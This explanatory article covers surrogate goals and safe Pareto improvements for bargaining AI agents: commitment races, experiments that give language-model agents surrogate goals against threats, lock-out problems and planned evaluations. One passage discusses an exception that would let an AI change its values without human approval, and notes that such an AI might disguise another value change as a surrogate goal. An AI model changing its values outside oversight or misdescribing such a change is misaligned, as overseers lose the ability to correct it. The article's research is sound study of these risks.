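The clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie. If both sides claim c per cent, where c is more than 50, the same rule leaves each with 200 − 3c per cent. The two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent would keep 20 per cent each instead of nothing. If both claim two-thirds or more, the rule destroys the whole pie, so it protects only against fairly small mistakes.

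The extra punishment discourages reckless claims. Without it, Bob could claim 70 per cent in case Alice had asked for only 30. If she had claimed 51, she would just cut him back to 49, the most he could have got by asking for less. With the extra punishment on both sides, he ends up with 28 per cent and she with 9.

The author began to doubt the argument within a day. The argument assumes that an agent can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be swayed by it. On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. Three days later, the author identified a flaw and called it potentially fatal.

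The flaw concerns opponents who have modified themselves so that they will carry out an ultimatum and can't negotiate. Alice could decide to refuse everyone except those who did this before they could have known that she would make an exception for them. Yielding to them loses her 4 instead of 10, and the exception can't have encouraged them, because they didn't know about it. But if enough agents make the same exception, those who bind themselves blindly and early do best, so agents again race to commit first.

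A reader had argued that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair bargainers often turn themselves into rocks and hide it, others will learn to suspect every rock, and the trick will stop working. The proposal's author came to think that this might better explain how races could end fairly. The explanation requires the agent that became a rock to have anticipated the refusal, even if it was too simple to simulate the agent that would refuse. The author suggests this may be possible if complex agents make such decisions by simple rules that a simpler mind can imagine, but is less sure than before that races end fairly. The author still thinks graded punishment could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

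### What remains of "surrogate goal first"

If Bob can predict Alice's whole course of action, he doesn't have to wait to see the order in which she takes her steps. Their order in time still matters because it determines which goals guide her when she decides how tough to be, but it affects Bob through the policy he predicts.

An updateless Alice chooses her entire policy at once, so she isn't constrained by when she carries out each part. Whether she becomes tougher depends on how she expects Bob to respond to a tougher policy. The table gives their average payoffs when a refusal leads to an executed threat with probability 0.6. Alice's payoffs are listed first and measured by her original goals.

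| | Bob accepts any surrogate goal | Bob accepts it only if it hasn't made Alice tougher |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays as tough as before | −4, +4 | −4, +4 |
| Alice refuses both kinds of threat | 0, −0.57 | −6, −0.6 |

If Alice has to take Bob's stricter rule as given, her best option is to leave her goals unchanged and pay. Bob does slightly better to accept the surrogate goal if he has to take her refusal as given. So each wants the other to adapt. If neither does, Bob harms her original goals and the surrogate goal achieves nothing. The merchant and the bandits could end up in the same position if each believed it had decided first.

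Between such agents, "surrogate goal first" has to mean that Alice's toughness does not depend on the protection she expects from the goal. This is close to foreknowledge independence, and no ordering in time can guarantee it. Order in time matters more for a causal decision theorist. She has to adopt the goal before she decides how hard to bargain and before threateners choose their targets. If Carol chooses her target by looking only at the goals in her May copy of Alice, she will threaten Alice's original goals, whatever order Alice follows in June.

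The race also gives agents a reason to treat commitments and surrogate goals differently. Committing to demand 60 per cent, or to refuse all threats, is dangerous for an agent that knows little about the others, because its commitment may clash with theirs. A surrogate goal leaves those decisions open and makes a clash less harmful, so it is a less risky choice for an agent that must commit to something early. But the agent needs to know something about Bob to choose a goal he will recognise and give it the right weight, and in learning this it may also discover what he has already committed to.

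## Surrogate goals in AI agents: experiments and early choices that cannot be undone

A surrogate goal protects Alice only if she takes a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on whether AI agents built on language models can do this for a principal, the person or organisation they act for. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own banknotes.

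### A threat to burn money

The researchers generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to pay for a listing in its online directory. Each scenario comes with three threats:

- an ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant
- a surrogate threat, in which ScamCo will burn as much money as the rumours would have cost it
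- a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The agent can only give in or refuse.

The models' normal behaviour caused two problems. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so they treated ordinary and surrogate threats alike without having a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to credible threats of overwhelming harm and to ignore empty or harmless ones. They then asked each model for 20 answers per scenario to measure how often it gave in to the ordinary threat.

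They compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and told the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The other two used a three-step procedure, with a separate prompt for each step:

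1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost.
3. The model answers the rewritten text, or the original if it found no such threat.

One version of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting. The last prompt contains no trace of the surrogate threat, so the model that receives it can't refuse on the grounds that burned money won't hurt the user. If the first two steps work perfectly, the agent is certain to treat both kinds of threat the same way.

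### Measuring equal treatment

For each scenario, let p₀ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The researchers estimated the average of

(p₁ − p₀)²

over all scenarios. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

With only 20 answers to each threat, chance alone can create a gap between the two observed rates of giving in. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the squared difference between the observed rates would still average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the amount they expected from chance, so some of their estimates are slightly below zero.

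They also checked that the agent hadn't changed in other ways. An agent that cared about burning money in general might waste its principal's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To test for this, they used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The last column of the table gives the approximate change in how often the models chose to prevent the burning.

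| Method | Equal treatment of surrogate and ordinary threats | Change where nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answer only | Much worse | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left the responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made the models noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't lower the scores of the similarly capable GPT-4.

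The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects. It didn't work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's.

All these models are old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may follow the simple prompt much more accurately, so the ranking of the methods may change. The finding that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat almost alike is more likely to hold, because even weak models did this.

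### What this tests in the argument about order

The case for adopting the surrogate goal first assumes that the agent will then respond the same way to both kinds of threat, a condition called concession equivalence. The experiments test this assumption, but they don't test how a rational threatener would interpret the order of the agent's steps, because the threats are fixed texts and nobody chooses between them.

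Concession equivalence is also not enough for the argument, since an agent that refuses every threat satisfies it. The experiments partly address this by comparing each agent with the same model before the surrogate goal was added, so an agent that came to refuse threats of every kind more often would score badly. But if a developer chose an unusually stubborn model because it was going to have a surrogate goal, the comparison would use that stubborn model as its baseline and would not detect the problem.

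Another weakness of the three-step procedure is that it doesn't make an agent care about surrogate threats when it decides how tough to be, even if the agent had the procedure before it made any commitment. Suppose someone offers the agent a contract that forbids it ever to pay a person who threatens to burn money. Nobody has made a threat yet, so there is nothing to rewrite in the first step, and the unmodified model considers the contract. Burned money doesn't hurt the agent's principal, so the model has good reason to sign.

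A developer could forbid the agent to make such commitments, or extend the rewriting to cover them. Fine-tuning might produce a more general dislike of burning money that also influenced the agent's commitments, but the training examples only cover responses to threats. Making the agent care about burning money only when it faces a threat has few side effects, but the argument about order depends on the agent also caring when it makes commitments.

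Errors that are small on average could still change which threat Bob makes. In the running example, he saves only 0.05 by carrying out the surrogate threat instead of the ordinary one, so he would return to the ordinary threat if the agent gave in to surrogate threats even 3 percentage points less often. The scenarios also remove any uncertainty about costs by giving both threats the same stated cost. Baumann regards uncertainty about how attractive each threat is as one of the main obstacles to using surrogate goals.

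Real targets also have more than two options. The owner of a business might answer a threat of hostile advertising with a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. An ordinary threat may also draw in a third party who wouldn't care about a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. If those agents could also see when the target had adopted its surrogate goal and made its commitments, the experiment could test whether they care about the order.

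### When the other side no longer has a reason to agree

A developer could give an agent a working surrogate goal that threateners still ignore. DiGiovanni calls this incentive lock-out, where all sides can carry out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), but an earlier action has left at least one of them without a reason to take part.

For example, suppose a company spends the spring training an AI to hold out for high prices and gives it a surrogate goal in the autumn. Other companies may suspect that the company was already planning the surrogate goal in the spring and made the AI tougher because of it, which would violate foreknowledge independence.

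The company could reduce this suspicion by keeping a dated copy of the AI from before it planned the surrogate goal. Others could then check whether the later version demanded more. The copy wouldn't prove when the planning began, but storing it would cost little, and the company couldn't honestly recreate it later.

Early AIs could also influence what later ones are willing to accept. DiGiovanni asks how much an AI's interest in SPIs will depend on the views about decision theory held by earlier AIs and people. Nothing automatically corrects those views, so they could persist even if nobody deliberately made them permanent.

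How much the timing of surrogate goals matters depends partly on whether other SPIs, such as renegotiation programs, work. Renegotiation programs require agents to verify how others would have behaved in different circumstances. If agents can't do this but can still verify a surrogate goal, DiGiovanni thinks adopting surrogate goals at the right time would become a priority.

### A rule against changing values

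Early decisions can also make it impossible to adopt an SPI, even if everyone would agree to it. DiGiovanni calls this implementation lock-out and gives the example of developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals. To keep their AI from becoming misaligned, they forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI can't adopt one, however much it might need it in later conflicts.

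There is a good case for the rule. An AI that can rewrite its values may make a mistake and then not correct it, because it will judge the change by its new values. Requiring approval gives people a chance to notice the mistake first. A rule without exceptions is also easier to check than one that depends on the AI's judgement.

The rule even helps surrogate goals in one way: if people have approved such a goal and the AI can't change its values without their permission, Bob has more reason to trust that the AI will keep the goal.

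DiGiovanni proposes making an exception to the rule only if the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't consult any humans. DiGiovanni thinks this would keep the option open with minimal risk of misalignment.

The AI would have to judge for itself whether both conditions were met. If its values were already slightly wrong, it might describe some other change as a surrogate goal. An enemy might also cut off its communications to trigger the exception. And if the exception covered every surrogate goal, the AI could use it to add one after another, each more attractive to threateners than the last. Developers could prevent this by allowing only one such change.

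The exception might also take effect too late. By the time a war has cut the AI off from every human, it has probably made demands and commitments while it had no stake in surrogate threats. It could then adopt a surrogate goal, but its opponents might have no reason to accept it. The exception also wouldn't help if the AI could still reach people but they took a week to approve a change it needed within an hour.

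Developers could avoid much of this by approving a surrogate goal in advance, or by including one from the start. They could then examine it without time pressure, and the AI wouldn't need permission to change its values during a war. But they would have to choose the goal before they knew who might threaten the AI, and a badly chosen goal could make the AI easier to exploit.

### Testing whether models make hasty commitments

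DiGiovanni's agenda, published in April 2026, includes plans to test whether current models would make such mistakes. Some tests would check whether a model makes or recommends commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them. Others would check whether the model fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs despite having the time and tools to do so.

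A model might also avoid SPIs because it has misunderstood them. The plans therefore include questions about whether an arrangement is an SPI, and checks for clear errors in reasoning about what other agents would want. A model should also know which questions experts still dispute. It would be overconfident, for example, if it stated as settled fact that a surrogate goal must always come first.

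The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests might use more realistic simulations, such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to test whether models do better after reading an explanation of SPIs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look only for unambiguous mistakes. This limits the risk of teaching models to avoid useful commitments, but it leaves out many of the cases where order matters most. For example, if Alice commits to refusing threats before adopting a surrogate goal, whether that was a mistake depends on how likely Bob is to carry out his threat and what he can infer from her commitment. The center expects that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it isn't sure how much it can learn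 about future models from today's.

Work on the tests has begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial evaluations of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The group was also building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about SPIs. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the first evaluations, possible next steps and a rough standard for unambiguous failures.

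Progress is slow because few people work on the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk put the total at the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff in its announcement of an August 2026 training course.

In November 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* reported experiments that used randomly generated games instead of language models to measure how often an SPI was available. Letting players commit to paying each other made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than they were under earlier methods. In one example, such payments help reduce each side's loss from a clash from 9 to 2 without making any other outcome worse for either side. An AI developer who rules out SPIs too early may therefore be giving up more than the earlier methods suggested.
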